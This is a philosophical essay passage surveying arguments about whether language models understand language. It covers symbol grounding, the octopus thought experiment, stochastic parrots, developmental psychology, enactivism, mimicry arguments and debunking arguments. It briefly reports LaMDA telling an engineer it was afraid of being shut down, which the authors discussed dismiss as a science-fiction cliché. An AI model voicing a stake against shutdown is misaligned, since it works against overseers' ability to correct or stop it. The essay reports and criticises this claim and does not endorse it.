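In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) set out to solve the problem raised by a map that places words only in relation to other words. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Learning it this way as a *second* language would be difficult but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would be impossible, because each definition would lead only to more meaningless symbols. He added in a footnote that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help.

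In Harnad's solution, a person first forms *iconic representations*, which are inner copies of the patterns that objects produce on her sense organs. These let her tell two horses apart. She also needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from everything she might confuse them with. Some of these may be innate, but she learns most from experience, and Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them. She can then attach the name "horse" to the category.

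Once some words have this kind of grounding, others can get theirs from descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, then so is "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. So Harnad required a direct connection to things for a starting set of words, but not for every word.

The 1990 argument was about programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, and Harnad did not count neural networks as programs of that kind. But a network trained only on text still receives only symbols from outside. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says an analogous problem, known as the vector grounding problem, therefore arises for such a network. A large body of text offers more than a dictionary, because it records how people use words as well as how they define them. In a footnote, Harnad rules out any help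 from this extra information, but he gives little argument for doing so.

Harnad has since been surprised by how well language models do, but he still says that ChatGPT doesn't understand. In *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), the journal version of a long dialogue with GPT-4, he adds that nobody understands how ChatGPT does what it does. He guesses that language, at a large enough scale, contains regularities that partly make up for the missing contact with things. He would be more impressed by a robot that could do everything people do with objects as well as with words. He also thinks that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that GPT-4 lacks this feeling as well as the grounding.

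Adding images to a text model gives it some of the contact with the world that Harnad asked for. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree. It ranks text-only models lowest because they are completely ungrounded, and it assumes that current multimodal models have a shallow understanding. Its main question is whether continuing with the same approach would make that understanding deep.

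### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's worry to the way developers train language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, such as "Open the window!", and I is the set of communicative intents, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Text supplies only the expressions, so on this view a system can't learn from text alone which intents go with them.

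In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" in similar conversations, so O says that, and A may be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say O would fail here, because to give a useful answer it would have to connect the words with actual sticks and bears.

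Searle assumed that the room's answers would be perfect and said that it still understood nothing. Bender and Koller instead predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test, so their claim is easier to check.

They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model. One answer suggested placing the sticks over one's head, and another suggested strapping them to one's chest and running away. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 produced seven, six, ten and five, and on one try no number. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. They also said that a model trained only on Java code couldn't work out what a program would output, and that one trained on text and photographs, with nothing connecting the two, couldn't say how many dogs in a picture were jumping.

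Current models have overcome these failures. A chatbot can now give sensible advice about a bear, such as backing away slowly instead of running, and can answer "three plus five" correctly. Models can also answer questions about photographs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write and run code, browse the web and adjust their actions based on the results, so a model can now find out what a Java program does by running it.

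Most of this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because they were talking about systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that a model might learn meaning from text paired with photographs or records of interaction, and might learn some aspects of meaning even from reading-comprehension exercises. Current models have had these kinds of training. Arithmetic is a more serious problem for their argument. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when its prompt included a few worked examples.

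Bender and Koller's own discussion of Java suggests why. Colleagues had pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary text contains many sums with their answers, which are much like unit tests, and nobody had to tell GPT-3 which sentences were sums.

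A weaker step in their argument is the claim that, without learning meaning, O could keep up the deception only by memorising infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, since people always have new things to say. O could instead have worked out general facts about how ropes, sticks and frightened people behave, and used them to answer questions that nobody had asked before. O might still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The octopus story depends on an assumption about whether text contains enough information for O to learn the rest, which is a question of fact.

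### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. It argues that the output seems coherent because readers are used to working out what other people mean and do the same with a machine's text. Much of the paper is about the harm this can do. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and a fluent translation gives readers little warning of such a mistake.

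The paper gives two reasons to think that no understanding is involved, the first of which is experimental. Models such as BERT had done well on comprehension tests by exploiting accidental cues in the wording, and did much worse once researchers removed the cues. On one test of reasoning about arguments, BERT's score fell to chance. These results were good evidence about BERT, but they provide little evidence about models built years later with different training.

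The other reason is that a model's text cannot reflect an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This doesn't follow, because a network can develop something its training data lacks in order to predict that data. GPT-3, for example, developed a way to add from data that contained sums but no adding machine. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text mirror the world to some extent, and that models trained on them understand language in an elementary way and are not parrots or "semantic zombies".

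The comparison with parrots is older than language models. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that Turing used it in 1950, when he said that an oral examination can show whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing's examiner finds out by asking further questions. Rapaport calls stochastic parroting a red herring for this kind of test, because the judge sees only the answers. He also compares a model's output to the track of Putnam's ant, because the observer is the one who sees something in it. He therefore claims only that people will treat a model that passes as if it were intelligent, not that it must be.

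### Origin and present processing

Searle's arguments are about a system's present processing. He said that a manufactured copy of a human nervous system could think, because "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He meant physical causes in a working brain, so he had no reason to deny that Swampman understands English. The robot reply is also about the present, since it requires a camera and legs but not years of using them. Harnad's position is in between, because he expects words to become connected to things mostly through a history of dealing with them, but his test is whether a system can now recognise and describe what its words refer to.

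Bender and Koller deny understanding because of what was missing from the training data, so they are arguing from origin. But they claim that meaning can't be *learned* from text alone, which is a version of the route claim. This doesn't imply that a system with the right abilities would lack understanding because of its past. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also starts from the training data, and draws a conclusion about what the trained model is doing. None of these arguments depends on the necessity claim. Adding photographs and practice to a model's training would partly meet Bender and Koller's objection, but Searle would say that the machine is still only running a program.

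## The view that understanding is built by acting and growing up in a world

A child spends about a year reaching for things, dropping them and spilling them before she says her first word, whereas a language model gets most of its practice at doing things after it has read trillions of words. Several psychologists and philosophers think this order matters. They think a child builds her understanding from what she does with things and people, and that words mean something to her because they become part of activities she has already begun.

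### From handling things to concepts

In *Genetic Epistemology*, the Swiss psychologist Piaget (1968) argued that knowing an object means acting on it and working out how it changes. He rejected the idea that knowledge is a copy of reality, because a person can check a copy's accuracy only by comparing it with the original. If all knowledge is copying, she can know the original only through another copy.

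His best-known experiments are about *conservation*, the fact that a quantity can stay the same while its appearance changes. A child agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount of water. The experimenter pours the water from one into a taller, narrower glass and asks again. At four or five, children usually say the tall glass has more, because the water comes up higher. At seven or eight, most say the amount is the same, and some explain that you could pour it back.

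Piaget thought it mattered most that the water can be poured back. The older child has acquired an *operation*, an action she can carry out and undo in thought. The younger child compares two states, low water and high water, while the older child sees the high water as the result of a pouring that another pouring would reverse.

Piaget thought that mathematics begins in the same way. A mathematician friend of his had, as a small boy, counted ten pebbles in a line. He counted them again from the other end, then put them in a circle and counted in both directions, and was astonished to get ten every time. He had learned that the order of counting makes no difference. Piaget argued that he learned this from his own actions of ordering and adding the pebbles, whereas a child who lifts stones and finds that some small ones are heavy learns something about the stones. The boy's pebbles only had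 to stay where he put them, which drops of water would not have done.

Piaget concluded that logic has its roots in coordinated action and not in language alone. He proposed to test this by looking for logic in children who can't talk yet, for example in how they sort things or match them one to one. If they do this before they can talk, children don't get all their logic from language. But a different kind of learner, such as a language model, might still get logic from language.

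The conservation experiments also leave some doubt about what the younger children lack. In 1974 the psychologists James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson laid out two equal rows of counters and had a "naughty teddy" mess up one of them. Many more children between four and six said the rows still had the same number than when the experimenter moved the counters. When an adult deliberately changes something and repeats her question, a child may reasonably suppose that she wants a different answer. So some of the children's mistakes probably came from misreading what the adult wanted rather than from misunderstanding quantity.

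### Thought that starts between people

In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, published in English decades after his death, the Soviet psychologist Vygotsky (1978) gave other people a much larger role in how understanding develops. His example is how a baby learns to point. She reaches for something too far away, and her hand stays in the air, making grasping movements. She isn't yet trying to communicate, but her mother sees what she wants and helps, so the failed grasp affects a person rather than the object. Later the child comes to understand the movement as pointing and directs it at people, and it becomes a simple gesture.

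Vygotsky thought that concepts, deliberate attention and logical memory also develop this way, first between people and then inside the child. His *Thinking and Speech* argues that even the meanings of a child's words take years to develop, so she and her father can use the same word for some time without meaning quite the same thing by it.

A language model gets no response from the text it reads. In later training, people do respond to its answers, which is a little more like what the mother does. But the baby was already trying to get something before her mother responded and gave that effort a new use. It's hard to say what the corresponding effort would be in a network that has only predicted text.

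*LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) applies Vygotsky's account to language models. (The ZPD, or zone of proximal development, is the range of things a child can do with help but not yet alone.) In an imagined example, a toddler called Amara wakes up and says something like "duck", though she may have been saying "yuk" about her nappy. Her grandfather assumes that she means something and takes her to the pond. She learns that this sound gets her a trip to the ducks, and only later that it refers to them. Wallis thinks that a model's text prediction resembles Amara's early thinking, in which she recalls what came next last time. Adults have to teach children to think with symbols that stand for things, and Wallis's version of the route claim is that models would need to be taught this too.

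The evidence that models are still at Amara's stage is thin. Wallis suggests that a model can play good chess by completing a familiar performance, with no idea of the pieces, because the written moves don't show which piece is which. It is easy to confuse the pieces from the notation, as Wallis does in taking "Nf3" and "Nc6" in a common opening to be the same knight at different times. The first is White's knight and the second is Black's. But a player who mixed up the pieces would soon try an illegal move. A model that gets through a long and unfamiliar game without trying one is probably keeping track of something the notation leaves out.

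Wallis also retells a story about an illiterate peasant who was shown a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log. He refused to leave the log out of the group, since tools are no use without wood. Wallis takes this as a sign that people can use language to coordinate work without referring to things. But the man was plainly talking about wood. He grouped things by how they are used together, not by kind.

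### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

In most learning, acting and perceiving happen together, so it is hard to tell whether a learner needs to act. Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the two in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark except for three-hour daily sessions in a lit carousel, which continued for up to eight weeks. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other around in a carrier. Both saw much the same scene moving in much the same way. The kitten in the carrier could move its legs, but doing so didn't move the carrier.

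Held and Hein then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a platform with a small drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop this kind of vision.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passengers could see the drop but had become generally slow to respond to what they saw. They had each kitten walk with one eye uncovered and ride with the other. The same kitten later succeeded on the cliff when it used the walking eye and failed when it used the riding eye, whereas a generally sluggish kitten would have failed with both. In another experiment, passengers that were later allowed to walk learned a simple response to an approaching surface, but they needed more hours than kittens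 that had always walked.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had been bored. Some of their kittens couldn't walk around but could watch toy cars race on a track, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Kittens that spent as long in the light with nothing interesting to look at did not. This counts against the claim that an animal has to walk to see depth. It doesn't show that a wholly passive animal could learn to see depth, because the kittens kept moving their heads to follow the cars. The boredom explanation also fits the 1970 result, since a kitten may pay less attention while it rides, whichever eye is open.

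By the late 1970s most psychologists in the field thought that moving oneself helps with this kind of learning but isn't essential. Irving Rock, who studied how people adapt to distorting lenses, had argued that movement matters only because it lets certain information register. If so, a learner might get that information in some other way, whereas Held's view implies that more hours in the carrier would never have been enough.

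In either case, the experiment is a poor guide to language models. Even the passenger had light, gravity and a body of its own, so it had far more contact with the world than a system that learns only from text. It was more like a model trained on video. The skill it failed to learn was seeing a drop, which is very different from understanding a sentence about one.

### From symbols back to the world

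gnowgi's *inversion thesis*, on which people start from the world and models start from finished symbols, turns the developmental view into a comparison with machines. gnowgi draws several consequences from it. An expert's quick judgments have been corrected by how things turned out, while a model's have been corrected by what people wrote, so it repeats their mistakes as fluently as their knowledge. This fits pretraining better than the later training in which a program earns credit only if it runs. A person's knowledge also changes with everything she does, but a model's weights stay fixed between training runs. That is true of the weights, though a model that learns halfway through a conversation that the stove is off can use the fact until the conversation ends.

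The thesis also applies to conservation. A model can describe Piaget's experiments accurately, but it never had the child's misleading impression of the tall glass and never had to overcome it. As gnowgi puts it, "a description of a reorganization is not the reorganization." This is true, but a person can understand conservation without going through the reorganization. A child who was never fooled by the tall glass would have had nothing to overcome, and nobody would say that she understood conservation any less. We would test her understanding by asking about other cases, such as when clay is rolled into a sausage or a little water spills during pouring.

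gnowgi still counts what a model knows as genuine knowledge, though of a different kind from the child's, and leaves open whether pictures, practice and robot bodies will eventually give machines the child's kind.

Other writers who emphasise the body also stop short of saying that a machine could never understand. Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, argues that language models can't replace all scientific theories of cognition, which must account for people as social animals with bodies, living among other people and their tools. That is a claim about how to study human thinking, and a machine can do a task correctly without being a good theory of how people do it, as a pocket calculator does with addition.

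In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs deny that models understand, but without relying on Bender and Koller's sharp line between form and meaning. They hold that people use language as they live together, and that this use leaves patterns in what they write. A text therefore preserves part of its writers' meaning, and a model can rearrange the patterns into something that makes sense to a reader, like someone making a collage.

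Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's lives in the Covid pandemic, asking whether it had had any strange experiences. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. GPT-3 could write this without living through a pandemic because many people had already written similar answers. Durt and colleagues think such common patterns explain a model's fluency better than a mind would, which is close to the evidence claim. They say they aren't identifying anything that computers could never replicate, so they need neither the necessity claim nor the route claim.

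### A creature with something to lose

Writers in the *enactive* tradition see thinking as something a living creature does in its surroundings. Some of them argue that all meaning grows out of things being good or bad for such a creature, even one as simple as a bacterium. Their usual example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar, which is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. On the enactive writers' view, a language model's words have no meaning for it because nothing is good or bad for it in the way sugar is good for the bacterium.

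gnowgi makes a version of this argument. Some states of an animal are compatible with its staying alive and others are not, and standards of truth and ethics develop from this first difference between good and bad. A model has only the objectives that its developers chose. Durt and colleagues bring up a related point in discussing LaMDA, a Google model that told an engineer it was deeply afraid of being shut down. They call this fear an old cliché from science fiction, and add that things that aren't alive "cannot literally die".

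Something like the stakes argument is plausible for words such as "danger" and "home". It also fits the baby in Vygotsky's example, who learned to point because she wanted something. Piaget (1962), in his comments on Vygotsky's work, denied ever treating realistic thinking as independent of a person's needs.

But it is much less clear why understanding a proof about prime numbers should depend on being able to die. A retired accountant who no longer cares about anything can still explain a tax return. An enactivist can answer that the argument is about the kind of caring that comes with being a living body, which she still has whatever her mood. The requirement is then just being alive, and the enactivist still has to explain what that contributes to her understanding of tax law.

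The argument also assumes that a mistake requires something to be at stake for whoever makes it. Teleosemantics instead explains mistakes as failures of function, and a kidney can fail at its function without caring about anything. But the failure is bad for the person whose kidney it is, so an enactivist can say that the standard comes from her life. A defender of teleosemantics will answer that selection alone can set a standard, and that training may do the same for a model. gnowgi calls it a hard philosophical question whether stakes matter for understanding, and the argument doesn't seem to settle it.

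The argument that understanding requires having something to lose does not depend on a creature's past. Swampman could starve the day after the lightning strike, so he would have as much at stake as anyone. Someone who accepts the argument can agree that Swampman understands, and so can reject the necessity claim.

### How a history can matter

The usual objection to these developmental arguments is that how someone acquired an ability doesn't determine what the ability is. One person may learn to read music from a teacher and another from a book, but both can read it. Piaget knew the objection well, because many philosophers held that the theory of knowledge should study knowledge as it is now and leave its development to historians and psychologists.

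Piaget replied that there is no fixed "now" to study. The physicist Louis de Broglie, for example, first accepted that chance is basic to physics and later argued the opposite. Since scientific knowledge is always changing, Piaget thought that anyone who wants to understand it has to study how it changes. This is a good reason to study development, but it doesn't follow that what a physicist knows at a given time depends on how she came to know it. Piaget left it to logicians and scientists to decide which of two states of knowledge is better, and they can do that without studying anyone's childhood development.

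A better reply is that development produces a kind of organisation that nothing else does. Vygotsky (1931) complained that psychologists were still quietly treating the child as a small adult, and his account of memory shows why he thought this was a mistake. A very young child remembers things without aids. An older one uses reminders, like a knot in a string. Later she seems to stop using them. Vygotsky says she has internalised the reminders and now remembers in a different way, although from outside it looks as though her first method has just improved. If he is right, two learners can give the same answers on a memory test while being organised quite differently because of what they did earlier.

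But on this reply, the organisation is what matters, and the history matters only as the way to get it. The reply therefore supports the route claim and counts against the necessity claim, because anything with the same organisation would understand just as well, even if it had never been a child. It also suggests that a missing history should be detectable. A simple test revealed that Held and Hein's passengers had missed something.

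Piaget and Vygotsky studied the route that children take, and they need only the route claim. Wallis needs it too. Some enactivists go further and say that a creature's own activity is part of perceptual learning as well as a cause of it. Even this doesn't amount to the necessity claim. Practising is part of learning to swim, but a newly made copy of a good swimmer could swim without ever having practised. To get the necessity claim, an enactivist would have to say that the copy doesn't really know how to swim. Davidson, who denied that Swampman has any thoughts, would have to say something similar about understanding, but most developmental writers don't need to.

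The claim that understanding must be built by acting and growing up in a world still needs evidence that other routes fail. People born without a limb or a sense provide some evidence on this, because they miss part of the usual experience of growing up. But Piaget and Vygotsky studied children when only humans had learned to hold a conversation, so they could describe one way of learning to think but had no other to compare it with.

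## The view that imitation cancels the evidence of fluent speech

Until a few years ago, anyone who could talk sensibly about kitchens had grown up among people and things, so sensible talk was excellent evidence of understanding. Developers have now trained machines to produce the kinds of sentences that such people write. On this view, fluent speech from such a machine is little evidence of understanding, even though the same words from a person would be strong evidence.

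### What makes something a mimic

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give the most careful version of the claim in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, borrowing the idea of mimicry from biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because predators associate it with toxic monarchs.

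Mimicry in this sense involves a *model* (the monarch), a *mimic* (the viceroy) and a *receiver* (the predator). The model has an easily observed feature, S1 (its wing pattern), that normally indicates another feature, F (toxicity). The mimic has a similar observable feature, S2. It counts as a mimic if the best explanation of S2 is that receivers treat S1 as a sign of F, and not that the mimic has F itself.

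Resemblance alone does not make something a mimic. A cloud may look like a dog, but it doesn't have that shape because of how anyone reacts to dogs. A mimic may also have the feature its appearance suggests, and some viceroys may well be toxic to some predators. But a bird that knew it was looking at a viceroy could not tell from the wings whether the butterfly was toxic.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's simplest example is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. A person who says "hello" normally intends to greet someone. The toy has no such intention, and makes the sound because of what the word means to children. They think language models have the same structure. If a person says that the capital of California is Sacramento, we can infer that she knows it. ChatGPT gives the same answer because its training favoured text that resembles human writing, which users will read as meaningful.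 They argue that we therefore can't infer from the answer alone that ChatGPT knows anything.

They support this by imagining changes to the world and to the texts. If people had written something else about California, the model would answer differently, even if the capital were still Sacramento. If the capital had moved but the texts had stayed the same, the model would still say Sacramento. But this is also true of a schoolgirl in Norway who learned the answer from a book, and she does know it. The better contrast is with a child learning a word. She says "blicket" when she sees one because she has understood that the word is for that thing, not mainly because she wants to sound like an adult.

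They conclude that nobody can infer consciousness in a mimic from the signs that would indicate it in a person, which leaves open whether the mimic is conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) applies the same reasoning to "linguistic understanding". He compares the situation to visiting a zoo whose keepers care only about pleasing naive visitors. The striped animal may be a zebra or a painted mule.

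The argument also applies to understanding, but less strongly. Schwitzgebel and Pober doubt that any further evidence could settle whether a mimic is conscious, because no theory of consciousness has general support. Understanding is easier to investigate, since a judge can ask about new cases and researchers can look inside the model. Their definition of a mimic also requires a gap between the sign and what it normally indicates. On an ability-based account of understanding, each new question the system answers well narrows that gap.

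Some AI systems do more than mimic. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, began by learning to predict human experts' moves. It then trained by playing against itself, which strengthened whatever led to wins, whether or not it looked like human play. Language models fall in between, because their later training often rewards correct answers. Schwitzgebel still thinks their humanlike output comes mainly from pretraining, so he considers suspicion reasonable for now. He says the argument would no longer apply to a system trained mainly on its success at complex tasks in the world. If he is right, the argument is probably stronger for a model's sympathetic remarks about a burnt dinner than for the same model's repair of a broken program, assuming it learned to repair programs by running them.

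Mimicking something well can also require having it. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests that at some point the best way to mimic a property may be to reproduce it. A butterfly that evolved to mimic the monarch's poison, and not just its looks, would be poisonous. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept something similar, saying that the obvious way to behave for a very long time as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. How much imitation weakens the evidence of fluent speech therefore depends on how hard it is to produce that speech without understanding.

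### Putting numbers on it

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you think, before hearing a system speak, that there is a 0.10 probability that it understands what people say to it. If it does, the probability that it will speak fluently is 0.95. If it is a mindless imitator, the probability is 0.90, almost as high. Then it speaks fluently. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it understands is now

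(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 0.105

The conversation has raised the probability from 10% to about 10.5%, which is hardly worth the trouble of having it. Now suppose instead that a mindless imitator would have had only a 0.001 probability of speaking like that:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.095 / 0.0959 ≈ 0.99

The words and the starting probability are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in how easily something without understanding could have said those words. The evidence claim is, in effect, that it could have said them easily.

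Developers would have kept adjusting a system until it was fluent, whether or not it understood, but this ruins fluency as evidence of understanding only if there are easy ways to become fluent without understanding. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 systems, of which 100 understand, and keeps only the fluent ones. With the first set of numbers, she keeps 95 that understand and 810 that don't. With the second, she keeps 95 that understand and about one that doesn't. She never checks for understanding in either case, yet in the second nearly all the systems she keeps understand.

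However, training readily produces shortcuts. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died or emphasised that the surgeon was a man. A system could solve the original riddle by recognising familiar words, so solving it is weak evidence of understanding, and solving an altered version is better evidence.

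Failing the altered version isn't conclusive either. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the man in the story was Noah. They understand the story but answer too quickly. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models may have made a similar mistake.

### Four ways to explain a mind away

Grzankowski and colleagues' main subject is a family of what they call *etiological debunking arguments*. These use facts about how a model came to exist, or how it produces its output, to break the link between its behaviour and some mental capacity. Some try to show that the capacity is *superfluous*, because we can explain the behaviour without it. Others try to *exclude* it, by showing that something the capacity requires is missing. Either kind can start from a model's training or from its mechanism, which gives four types:

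| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **From training** | Models learned from text full of descriptions of experiences, which explains why they describe experiences. We needn't suppose that they have any. | A system can learn to write coherently by predicting words or by living among speakers, but only living among speakers produces understanding. |
| **From mechanism** | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next token. We needn't suppose that it believes them. | A model's output comes from multiplying matrices, which happens without a body, and pain requires a body. |

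The evidence claim is closest to the first type. Grzankowski and colleagues say a superfluity argument must pass two tests to work. Accepting the debunking explanation must mean rejecting the mental one (*Competition*), and the debunking explanation must be the better of the two (*Better Explanation*).

Grzankowski and colleagues think many of these arguments fail the first test. A woman pulls her hand away from a burner because certain neurons fired, and also because she noticed that it was hot. Few people think the first explanation rules out the second, so anyone who says "it's only matrix multiplication" has to explain why models are different. Explanations from training have a similar problem, because one way a model can get good at continuing texts like "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is by learning some logic. But Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception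 for a model's reports of its own experiences, where they think training on human reports plausibly does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious.

On the second test, simplicity favors an explanation only if it is otherwise as good as its rival. Debunking explanations are usually defended as simpler because they don't add any mental states, but "It was trained to predict text" fits anything a model might write, so it predicts very little. The claim that a model can keep track of what people believe predicts more. In a standard test for children, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can keep track of beliefs, it should also pass other tests of that ability. A critic might say that the training explanation predicts the opposite, that small changes to the story will make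 the model fail. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. The facts about training fit both that hypothesis and the hypothesis that the model keeps track of beliefs.

This is a good answer to someone who concludes from a model's training that it doesn't understand. It works less well against the evidence claim, which doesn't need to pass the Competition test. Suppose a student passes an exam, and her teacher then finds out that she had a copy of the answers. She may still understand the subject, and she may never have looked at the answers. But her mark is now much weaker evidence that she understands, because she could have got it without understanding. Training on trillions of words similarly weakens the evidence from any answer that a model could have picked up from those words, though it does so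 much less for an answer that nobody had written down.

An exclusion argument has to show that a model lacks something and that the mental capacity in question requires it. Grzankowski and colleagues find both hard to establish. For example, a network might learn to represent what readers think and want, especially when training rewards answers people prefer, and it is hard to prove that it hasn't. It is also hard to show what a capacity requires, and cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness needs a body. An argument that a model can't understand because it never lived among speakers needs something very like the necessity claim, so the disputes about Swampman apply to it too.

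Grzankowski and colleagues call the prospects for such arguments "bleak", but they don't claim to have shown that models have minds. They favour a modest view on which people may credit models with beliefs and knowledge in an undemanding sense, but should be much more careful about crediting them with consciousness.

### The mimicry trap

If the claim about evidence depends on how easily something without understanding could produce a given performance, the answer should change as the performances get harder. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro complains that some sceptics never change their answer. The trap has three parts. Someone is already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing can't have some capacity. The thing then behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. The person then reclassifies the behaviour as imitation, so that nothing could ever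 count against the original view.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in the style of her time. Printers did not believe she had written it, so in 1772 eighteen prominent men examined her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". He did not name any fault in the poems that a better poem could have corrected. Gilestro says the comparison concerns only the form of the mistake, not the wrong done to her.

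The men who doubted Wheatley had no good reason to think that she was imitating poetry without understanding it, whereas everybody knows that developers train models to reproduce human text. Gilestro accepts that the way something was made is real evidence about it. He imagines people finding one of today's models in an alien probe, with no record of its origin, and expects that many would be readier to call it intelligent than they are now. Schwitzgebel and Pober also explicitly treat history as evidence, and they take no position on whether Swampman has a mind. They think we should assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, since humans would otherwise be strangely lucky, but that we should drop the assumption if we learn that something is a mimic. They still disagree with Gilestro about how much a system's origin should count once there is plenty of other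 evidence.

One of the animal examples from Gilestro, who studies insects, illustrates good evidence against mere imitation. Bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. When it was their turn, they rolled the nearest ball. A bee that was only copying would have rolled the one it had seen move.

Gilestro wants sceptics to say what would change their minds. Suppose that models keep improving at new tasks until they match or exceed human experts. At what point would a sceptic agree that this is no longer mimicry? He sets three conditions on the answer:

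1. It must describe a test that someone could run, so "genuine understanding" won't do.
2. Passing the test must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
3. The sceptic must choose the test beforehand and accept the result.

Bender and Koller do fairly well here because they published predictions of particular failures. Schwitzgebel and Pober also do reasonably well, since they say that their argument would no longer apply to a system trained mainly by interacting with the world, and that even a mimic could be credited with the real capacity if someone showed that its performance required it. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff similarly ask people who call models "just" next-token predictors to say which essential capacity is missing.

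Gilestro accepts several kinds of scepticism. He thinks evidence can bear on the open questions of whether a model's symbols connect to things in the world, whether it can recognise standards of correctness as standards, and whether predicting text produces only a simulator of conversation. He also allows that meaning might require a body or a place in social life, though he regards these as questions about meaning, not intelligence. He accepts the objections that a model has no goals of its own, or that a benchmark rewards good test-taking, when they concern a particular system or test. He disagrees only when someone uses one of these points to rule out all possible evidence.

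His own claim is limited. By intelligence he means the ability to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and he says someone could accept that models have this ability and still deny that they understand. He applies the same standard to "real understanding" as to any other hidden property. Like an electron, it is a legitimate thing to posit if it affects something besides the verdict it was introduced to support. In terms of the earlier example, Schwitzgebel and Pober say that fluent speech is about as likely with or without the hidden property. A sceptic in the trap says this about every possible observation, so no evidence can change the probability.

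That is a serious charge against anyone who presents the denial of understanding as a finding. It works less well against the necessity claim. Defenders of teleosemantics say that understanding depends on a certain history, and people can often find out whether something has that history, though not by testing its performance. The history is also supposed to explain how a thought can be mistaken. That explanation isn't empty, although Nanay rejects it.

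### Whether readers need a mind behind the words

People also read to learn about the world, and for that it may not matter whether the writer understands anything. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT argues that it usually does matter. Even if two people who think in quite different ways publish identical texts, the difference can affect a reader, according to TsviBT, because a person who asserts something puts her reputation behind it. Readers can ask what she meant, how she knows and what she is still unsure of, and over the years they can track how often she is right. TsviBT writes that a sentence from a model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and that people should not publish such sentences as though someone had written them.

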